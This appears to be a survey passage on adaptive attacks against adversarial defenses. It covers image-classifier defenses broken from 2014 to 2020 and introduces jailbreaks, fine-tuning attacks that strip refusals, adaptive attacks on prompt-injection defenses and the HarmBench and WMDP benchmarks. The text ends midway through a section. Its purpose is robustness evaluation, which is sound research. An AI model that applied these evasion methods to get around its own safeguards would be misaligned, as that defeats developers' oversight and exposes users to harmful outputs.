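# Adaptive attacks on latent-space defenses for language models, compared with the image-classifier defenses of 2014–2020

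## Attacks, defenses and what a robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Researchers had shown how to fool the simple classifiers in spam filters by 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks, and a large research field grew from that work. Between 2014 and 2020 most published defenses for image classifiers failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Since 2024 the same has happened to three defenses for large language models, the systems behind chatbots: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and tamper-resistant training.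 All three try to make a model safe by changing its internal computations.

Both histories turn on what it means when a test finds no successful attack, and that depends on how attackers search.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. For images, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the classifier mislabels. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical limit is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which is too little for a viewer to notice.

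Finding such an image is an optimization problem. During training, a number called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its learned parameters) to push the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and pushes the loss up by changing the input:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

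Here *x* is the original image, *y* its true label, *θ* the weights, *δ* the change to the image and *ε* the most any pixel may change. The limit *ε* is a crude substitute for the requirement that a person would still see the same picture, since a real attacker has no particular reason to respect it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

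### Why random tests miss the worst case

A simple classifier might take 1,000 inputs, multiply each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and add up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Suppose a photograph of a cat scores +0.5, and an attacker may change every input by 0.1. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the thousand changes together lower it by 1.0. The photograph now scores −0.5, and the classifier labels it "dog".

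If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the individual effects are as large as before, but most of them cancel. The net change grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score typically moves by about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. The cat's score stays between 0.4 and 0.6 in nearly every trial, and the chance of it falling below zero is less than one in 10⁵⁴. A tester could therefore run a billion random trials without seeing an error, even though an attacker defeats the same classifier at the first attempt.

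*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the arithmetic. If the weights have an average size *m* and there are *n* inputs, the worst-case change moves the score by *ε* × *m* × *n*. This effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of a random change grows with its square root, and an image classifier may have hundreds of thousands of inputs. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the geometric version, in which a small change is enough to change the classification whenever the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector.

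Goodfellow and his coauthors also showed the effect on real data. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong after the worst-case change. In another experiment, they compared ways of hardening a neural network that misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images. Training it on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%. Training it on randomly perturbed images left the error at 86% to 90%, depending on the kind of noise, so random noise was nearly useless for defense, as it is for testing.

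It is less clear whether this linear picture also explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against it, finding that networks behaved in an unusually non-linear way along adversarial directions, where the theory predicts linear behavior. It is safer to use the example to illustrate the gap between the average and worst case than to explain where adversarial examples come from. A tester can estimate the average case by taking the mean of a few hundred samples, but random sampling can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues treat this difficulty as central to robustness evaluation. For example, a system that fails once in a billion tries has just under a 0.1% chance of failing even once in a million random tests.

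### Projected gradient descent

In a linear classifier the attacker can read the worst direction off the weights. In a deep network that direction changes from point to point, so the attacker has to search. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned into the reference attack for image classifiers. It repeats three steps:

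1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the loss.
2. Move every pixel a small amount in that direction.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region. Any pixel that has drifted more than *ε* from its original value goes back to the limit.

In symbols, with step size *α* and Π for the projection:

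$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Taking a single step of full size *ε* gives the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which needs less computation.

This kind of search can get stuck at a local maximum, so attackers repeat it from different random starting points. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images. The runs ended in different places, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They then used the same search in a defense called adversarial training, which attacks the model as it learns and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

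$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The search gives only a lower bound on the true worst case. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable, but an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the search was poor. One cause of a poor search is gradient masking, where a defense makes the gradients useless but the harmful inputs still exist.

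### Forbidden answers

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more text, one token at a time. The attacker usually wants an answer that the developer has trained the model to withhold, such as help with a cyberattack, rather than the wrong label sought in attacks on image classifiers. In refusal training, developers train the model on examples of harmful requests and on human judgments of good and bad replies until it recognizes and declines such requests. An input that gets around the refusal is commonly called a jailbreak, and it is the language-model counterpart of the altered photograph.

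Two parts of the image definition do not apply to language models. The attacker need not stay close to an original input, because any text that obtains the forbidden answer will do. Text is also discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness, and a gradient gives only a rough indication of which token to swap for which. This makes automated attacks slow. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), then the best-known gradient method for text, took 20 minutes on a data-center graphics processor to produce a single attack input against a mid-sized model. People often do better by trial and error, so a failed automated search is weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier.

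### What the attacker knows and may change

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change, what resources they have, and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a defense is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could simply replace the image. Critics must also keep to the threat model. If a defense is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

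An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and internal states and compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) divide the black-box case further, according to whether the attacker also sees the probabilities behind each output or only the finished text. They assume a large computing budget in every case. In their view, a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is not comparable to cryptography, where breaking the encryption would take more computation than anyone has available.

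For language models, the most important difference is often whether the weights are public. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, which gives them permanent white-box access and lets them fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker uses this method to remove the refusals that developers used it to install. The attacker then needs no adversarial input, because the model itself has changed. A company that serves its model over the internet avoids most of this risk, but not all of it if customers can fine-tune the model through the company's service.

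Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how the defense works. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, in the English wording of *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), requires that a system "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Only the key may be secret, because users can replace a leaked key but can't easily replace the whole design.

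In machine learning, Kerckhoffs's principle means that a defense must hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and his coauthors allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A defender may therefore keep secret the new random numbers it draws for each input, but not a fixed random vector that it adds to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtraction.

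A static evaluation tests every defense against the same fixed set of known attacks, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets. Known attacks were designed for older defenses, so a new defense may stop them for reasons that have little to do with safety. Nasr and colleagues tested both approaches on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defenses against instructions hidden in the material a model reads, which make the user's own task more prominent in the prompt. The fixed attacks of a standard benchmark succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Athalye and colleagues observe that defenders also have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that no attack works and a single working attack is enough to refute them.

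### HarmBench and WMDP

The usual yardstick for language models is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If an attack produces *N* inputs, and a judge *c* gives the model's answer to each one a 1 for harmful or a 0 for harmless, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's answer and *y* the behavior the attacker wants.

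The measured ASR depends heavily on the judge and on details that earlier papers had not standardized. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which a tester cuts off the model's answers could shift ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods. Many older judges also misjudged easy cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies. HarmBench was their attempt at a common standard. It has 510 harmful behaviors (400 in text and 110 that involve images), a fixed answer length, and a language model fine-tuned to judge everything except copyright cases. An attack counts as successful if the model tries to comply, even if the malicious program it writes does not run. This separates a model's safety from its competence, but it also means that a HarmBench score measures compliance and not how much harm the answers could do.

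The first HarmBench comparison tested 18 attacks on 33 models, and every model did poorly against at least one attack. An average over attacks can hide such weaknesses. Suppose ten attacks each succeed on a different 5% of requests. The average attack success rate (ASR) is 5%, but an attacker who tries all ten gets half of the forbidden answers. A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything, so a test also needs to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

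Some defenses aim to remove dangerous knowledge altogether, and the natural way to measure them is to test the model on that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Guessing gives about 25%, so a successful defense should push the score toward that level while leaving general knowledge intact. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the question writers chose knowledge that is closely related to it or leads up to it. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks what a malicious user would need. They do not read a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows. However, a model can also score low because something prevents it from expressing knowledge it still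 has.

### From outputs to activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and sends the results to the next. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and together they make up the model's latent space, also called its representations. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, the activations change with each input. They encode what the model has computed from the text so far, in a form that people can only partly interpret.

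Defenders turned to activations because attackers kept getting around defenses that worked on outputs. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests that look harmful, but attackers found requests that did not trigger the refusal. A filter on the finished text fails if the attacker persuades the model to encode its answer. Training against a known attack helps mostly against that attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on GCG inputs and reduced GCG's attack success rate to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for a widely used model with ordinary safety training, but the gains were smaller against attacks that worked differently. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but fine-tuning can reintroduce it. The inputs that lead to a given harmful answer are practically endless. If they all produce similar internal states, a defender who changes those states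 would not need to foresee each input. Alongside their benchmark, Li and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text and preserves them on ordinary text.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early problem with training on perturbed activations. They tried adversarial training on the hidden layers of image networks as well as on their inputs. When nothing limited the size of the activations, the networks made them very large, so the perturbation became small by comparison.

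## How image-classifier defenses were broken, 2014–2018

A year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on adversarial changes to each layer's outputs, recomputed as the network learned. It misread fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a conventionally trained network of the same size. Training on changes to the higher layers seemed to help more than training on changes to the image. However, they measured accuracy on ordinary digits, so the result is not evidence of robustness.

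Szegedy and colleagues were one of the two groups that discovered adversarial examples in neural networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network. In one demonstration, a network labeled every altered photograph an ostrich. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with random noise that made the images hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero.

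They also found that an adversarial example made for one network often fooled another, even one trained on different images. This effect is called transfer. Among six digit classifiers, the share of examples that transferred ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Attackers who cannot get useful gradients from a defended model can use transfer to get around the defense, by making adversarial examples for an undefended model and reusing them on the defended one.

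Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical by replacing this slow search with their one-step fast gradient sign method. They trained and tested the network with the same attack, so the drop in error they reported showed only that the network resisted that attack. When the network was wrong, it still gave its mistaken labels an average probability of 81.4%.

### Defensive distillation

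The last step of a classifier turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. The function that does this is the softmax, and it can include a temperature *T*:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

Here *zᵢ* is the logit for label *i*. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one pushes the largest toward 1. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, built a defense on this setting, with four steps:

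1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues wanted a smoother network, in which a small change to the image causes only a small change in the output. Since attackers follow gradients, they treated smaller gradients as a sign of robustness. On 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the defense raised the number of images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908.

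Their test attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. They tried to make the classifier give each of 100 images each of the nine wrong labels. The defense cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

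The weak point was the fourth step. Papernot and colleagues had shown that a higher temperature shrinks every gradient if the logits stay fixed. They expected the weights to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but noted that this needed further analysis. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the logits do not stay fixed. A network that has to give confident answers while the temperature divides its logits by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

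If the top logit in an ordinary network leads the next by 5, the runner-up has a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the gradient is usable. If the lead grows to 500, that probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is far too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. The ranking of the labels stays the same, however, and the same change to the image would still alter it.

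An attacker can undo the effect by dividing the logits by 100 again before computing the gradient. With this and two other small changes to Papernot's own attack, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled digit classifier, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their follow-up the next month, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three stronger attacks, each for a different measure of distance, and all three succeeded on every image. Distillation did force the attacker to make larger changes, raising the average Euclidean distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner considered this benefit marginal.

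Carlini and Wagner also tested whether temperature affected robustness. In the original experiments on MNIST, raising it from 1 to 100 had reduced attack success from 91% to 0.45%. They saw the same decline when they reran the old attack, but with their own attack, the temperature was unrelated to how much they had to change the image (a correlation of −0.05).

Transferring adversarial examples from an undefended network also worked, provided that network misclassified them with high confidence. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the logits, and they could not explain why. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classifies defensive distillation as gradient masking.

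### Ten ways to detect adversarial images

Because it was hard to classify adversarial images correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who did not know a detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its design but not its trained weights.

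Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their authors had believed, even against the attacker who was unaware of the detector. One of the six was a second neural network that took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as its input. It caught 99% of the images made with two older attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images, which would make it useless in practice.

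The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. In most cases, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single quantity to optimize, to find images that fooled both. This succeeded every time against a detector that had caught 98.5% of adversarial digits, with changes only 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

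One detector used principal component analysis, which breaks images down into patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. It flagged images that made heavy use of the patterns that varied least, and it separated adversarial MNIST digits from real ones very well. This worked because MNIST digits sit in the middle of an empty frame, so those patterns consist almost entirely of border pixels that are always black. The attacks had put faint marks on the border, which an attacker could avoid by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between adversarial and real images.

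Three of the ten detectors used hidden layers, on the theory that these capture what an image means and not just its pixels. One estimated how typical an image's last hidden layer was for its label. On MNIST, attackers had to nearly double the size of their changes to evade it, enough that people could begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10 it failed completely, because it rated 80% of the adversarial images as more typical than the originals.

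The most resistant detector ran the network many times, each time with a random part switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They found that the quantity they were optimizing varied too widely in scale for gradient descent to work. After they replaced it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be five times as large as for an undefended network, but they were still invisible.

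### Three kinds of gradient masking

By 2018 researchers routinely tested defenses with strong iterative attacks, but many new defenses interfered with the gradients those attacks needed, as distillation had. Athalye and colleagues grouped the causes into three types and gave a remedy for each. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step in the defense has no useful derivative. For example, suppose a classifier rounds a single number *x* to the nearest whole number, then answers "cat" for 0 and "dog" for 1. At *x* = 0.4 the answer is "cat". Moving to 0.41 changes nothing, because both numbers round to 0. The gradient is zero there, as it is almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to decide which way to change *x*. But an adversarial example is only 0.2 away, because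 0.6 rounds to 1 and the answer becomes "dog".

The remedy is a differentiable stand-in, which Athalye and colleagues named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the real defense to get the real output, but computes the gradient as if the awkward step were a smooth function that resembles it. For rounding, the obvious choice is the function that returns its input unchanged, whose derivative is 1. If *g* is the awkward step and *f* the classifier behind it, then

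$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the example, the attacker uses the stand-in's gradient to see that *x* should increase, and after a few small steps the answer flips. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the search takes longer, but the errors tend to average out. The attacker must still compute the output with the real function. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in to compute both the output and the gradient, the attack became far weaker or failed.

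Thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, has this kind of gradient. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the code stays the same until the brightness passes 0.7. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for the encoding and reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The defenders had trained the network against their own attack for encoded inputs, which was weak, so the network had not learned to resist a strong one.

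**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random choices each time they run. One defense resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice shows how to fool the classifier under that choice, but may not work on the next run, which uses another. The researchers who proposed it tested an attack on a small, fixed set of these choices, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

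The attacker can instead average over the randomness. The method, called Expectation over Transformation, relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

where *t* is one random transformation. At each step the attacker draws new transformations and follows their average gradient, which leads to an image that fools the classifier under nearly all of them. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

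**Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a defense passes the input through a very long series of computations. The overall gradient is the product of the gradients of the individual steps. Fifty steps with a gradient of 0.5 give about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty with a gradient of 1.5 give more than 600 million, so the overall gradient is either too small or too unstable to follow. Exploding gradients come up again with TAR, a tamper-resistant training method for language models.

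Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers *z* into a realistic image *G(z)*. Before classifying an image, the defense runs a long search for the closest image the generator can produce, and classifies that one instead. The generator is supposed to produce only natural-looking digits, so the adversarial change should disappear.

Attackers can get around this by reparameterization, which means searching over a different variable. The attacker changes *z* directly instead of changing the image and tracing the effect back through the defense's long search. Every candidate *G(z)* is an image that the generator can produce, so a perfect version of the defense would leave it unchanged, and the attacker needs a gradient through the generator only once. The attack found adversarial digits every time, with changes about 1.5 times as large as for an undefended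 classifier.

Reparameterization showed that the idea behind Defense-GAN was unsound, but it did not defeat the real Defense-GAN, whose search is imperfect and changes even these images slightly, which is enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used a differentiable stand-in for the search, which succeeded 45% of the time. They also used a stand-in against PixelDefend, a similar defense with a different kind of generator, so reparameterization did not break a working defense in these experiments.

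### The nine ICLR 2018 defenses

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues looked at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven defenses completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, while staying within the threat model defined in each paper.

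| Defense | Kind of masking | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
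| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

These figures are for each defense alone, without any adversarial training that its authors added. They are not a ranking, because the datasets and the permitted changes differ. ImageNet, for example, is a much harder dataset of large photographs.

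Some of the original papers already contained evidence of masking. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses.
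- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack's search has failed. In each case, an attacker with more power or a better method does no better. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack but only 67% against images transferred from another model. The Defense-GAN paper reported that an attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeded at most 30% of the time, although such an attacker could substitute a picture of a different digit. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their list does not catch every case.

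### Defenses that used internal features

Two of the seven defenses that masked gradients worked on activations, as the later defenses for language models do. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some activations in each layer to zero, with larger ones more likely to be kept. The original evaluation used attacks with only a single gradient step. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

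The other was a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed as a way to study adversarial examples. LID describes how an input's nearest neighbors are spaced. If *rᵢ* is the distance to the *i*-th nearest of *k* neighbors, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\left(r_k/r_i\right)}$$

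The LID is about 1.7 for four neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 12.5 for four at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. A high value means that the input has no close neighbors and that the nearest ones are all about equally far away. Ma and colleagues measured these distances between activations in each layer and found much higher LID values for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. They then trained a simple classifier on the LID values from all layers to tell the two kinds of image apart.

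Athalye and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added the LID score to the quantity the attacker minimizes, but it never succeeded. They traced the failure to the search. The gradient points toward the image's current neighbors, but those neighbors change as the image changes, so the old direction is no longer the right one. A failed adaptive attack can therefore be as misleading as a failed standard one, as a 2020 study of thirteen defenses showed at length.

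Breaking the LID detector required no adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked the plain classifier, ignored the detector, and looked for images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of them as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, likewise found that LID was unreliable when they varied the confidence of the adversarial examples, and ineffective against examples made on a different network. High LID appears to be a property of the particular attacks that Ma and colleagues studied, not of adversarial images in general. Ma and colleagues told Athalye's group that they had not intended LID as a defense, so these results show that the detector fails but do not refute a claim of security.

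### Why adversarial training held up

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for adversarial training. Their attacks left 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% against their own strongest attack. In the original evaluation, they had also checked for all five warning signs of masking.

The main reason is that training included the attack, running projected gradient descent against the current network for each batch of images. A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin supports this procedure. It shows that, under certain conditions, a training step that lowers the network's loss on the worst-case image also lowers its worst-case loss. These conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

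This only works if the attack inside the loop is strong. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in three ways and compared the accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On iterative attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks classified almost all images altered by those attacks correctly, and did even better on them than on ordinary images, but it had no resistance to an iterative attack. A one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognize them without becoming robust. The network trained on iterative attacks was much less accurate against the one-step attack, but its accuracy did not collapse against a stronger one.

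Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about eight percentage points, and more than half of the attacked images still fooled the network. Some small networks trained this way learned only to give the same answer for every image. Athalye and colleagues add that others had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

The result also applies only to the changes that the threat model allows. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small for *every* allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. But they could only search for the worst change, not prove they had found it, and even a perfect search would not cover changes outside the limit. They found that their MNIST network also resisted some changes measured by Euclidean distance, even though they had not trained it on such changes. Athalye and colleagues judged protection under other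 distance measures to be limited, citing a later attack on the same MNIST model.

That network's weights help explain why. Its first layer had learned to filter out any pixel darker than a threshold, so small changes to the black background did not affect later layers. This works well against an attacker who may change every pixel slightly, but it gives no protection against changes large enough to cross the threshold. When Mądry and colleagues tested the network with larger changes than it had trained on, its accuracy dropped sharply just past the training limit.

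## Why defenses tested with adaptive attacks still failed, 2018–2020

In 2017, almost nobody who proposed a defense had tested it with an adaptive attack. About a third did so in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defenses to find out whether the better tests had led to better defenses.

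ICLR and two other leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted all thirteen defenses, so independent reviewers had already considered them sound. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defense they picked. They got around all thirteen using techniques that were already well known, though a sample chosen for variety can't show what share of all published defenses would fail. Twelve of the thirteen defense teams replied and confirmed the findings.

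Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all of the thirteen defenses had already faced an adaptive attack by their own authors. Their accounts of the individual defenses identify three whose papers included no explicit adaptive attack.

### What went wrong in the authors' own attacks

One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an older defense. ME-Net discards random pixels and then reconstructs the image before classifying it. The attack in the ME-Net paper used a differentiable approximation of the reconstruction, as Athalye and colleagues had done with similar defenses, but it did not average the gradient over the random choice of pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues added this averaging, the accuracy of a version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%. The same network design achieves more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

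Mixup inference blends each image with other, randomly chosen images. For its adaptive attack, the paper ran several attacks, each of which failed, and averaged their results. It should have averaged the gradients at every step, which would have given each attack a direction to follow. The paper's results hinted that this attack was weak, since on an adversarially trained network it did little better than one that ignored the defense.

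Other authors stopped their attacks too early. An ensemble of networks trained to disagree with each other had a reported accuracy of 48% against attacks of only ten steps. Larger steps alone reduced this to 26%, and more steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of search reduced it to zero.

k-Winners-Take-All deliberately makes gradients useless to an attacker by setting all but the largest activations in each layer to zero. The paper considered transfer from a separately trained copy the strongest attack that doesn't need the model's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy. They instead averaged the gradient over many points near the image, which gave a usable direction for the attack and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

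Seven of the thirteen have comparable figures for accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after the retest:

| Defense | Under earlier attacks | After the retest |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | 57% | 44% |
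| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The attacker could change each pixel by about 8 brightness levels, or between 2 and 3 for ensemble diversity. The last three defenses kept much of their accuracy, but all three include adversarial training, and the retests provide little evidence that anything else helped. The network used in Mixup inference scored 42.5% without the blending. ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training were less accurate than ordinary adversarial training.

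### A classifier that relied on internal features

A generative classifier scores each label by how well a model of that label's images accounts for the picture. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma proposed one in 2019 that, for CIFAR-10, worked in four steps:

1. Pass the photograph through part of an ordinary trained network and keep the activations of an intermediate layer.
2. For each label, use those activations to draw ten short lists of random numbers, and try to reconstruct the activations and the label from each list.
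3. Combine four measures of how well this went, and choose the label with the best total.
4. Reject the image if its probabilities across the labels look unusual.

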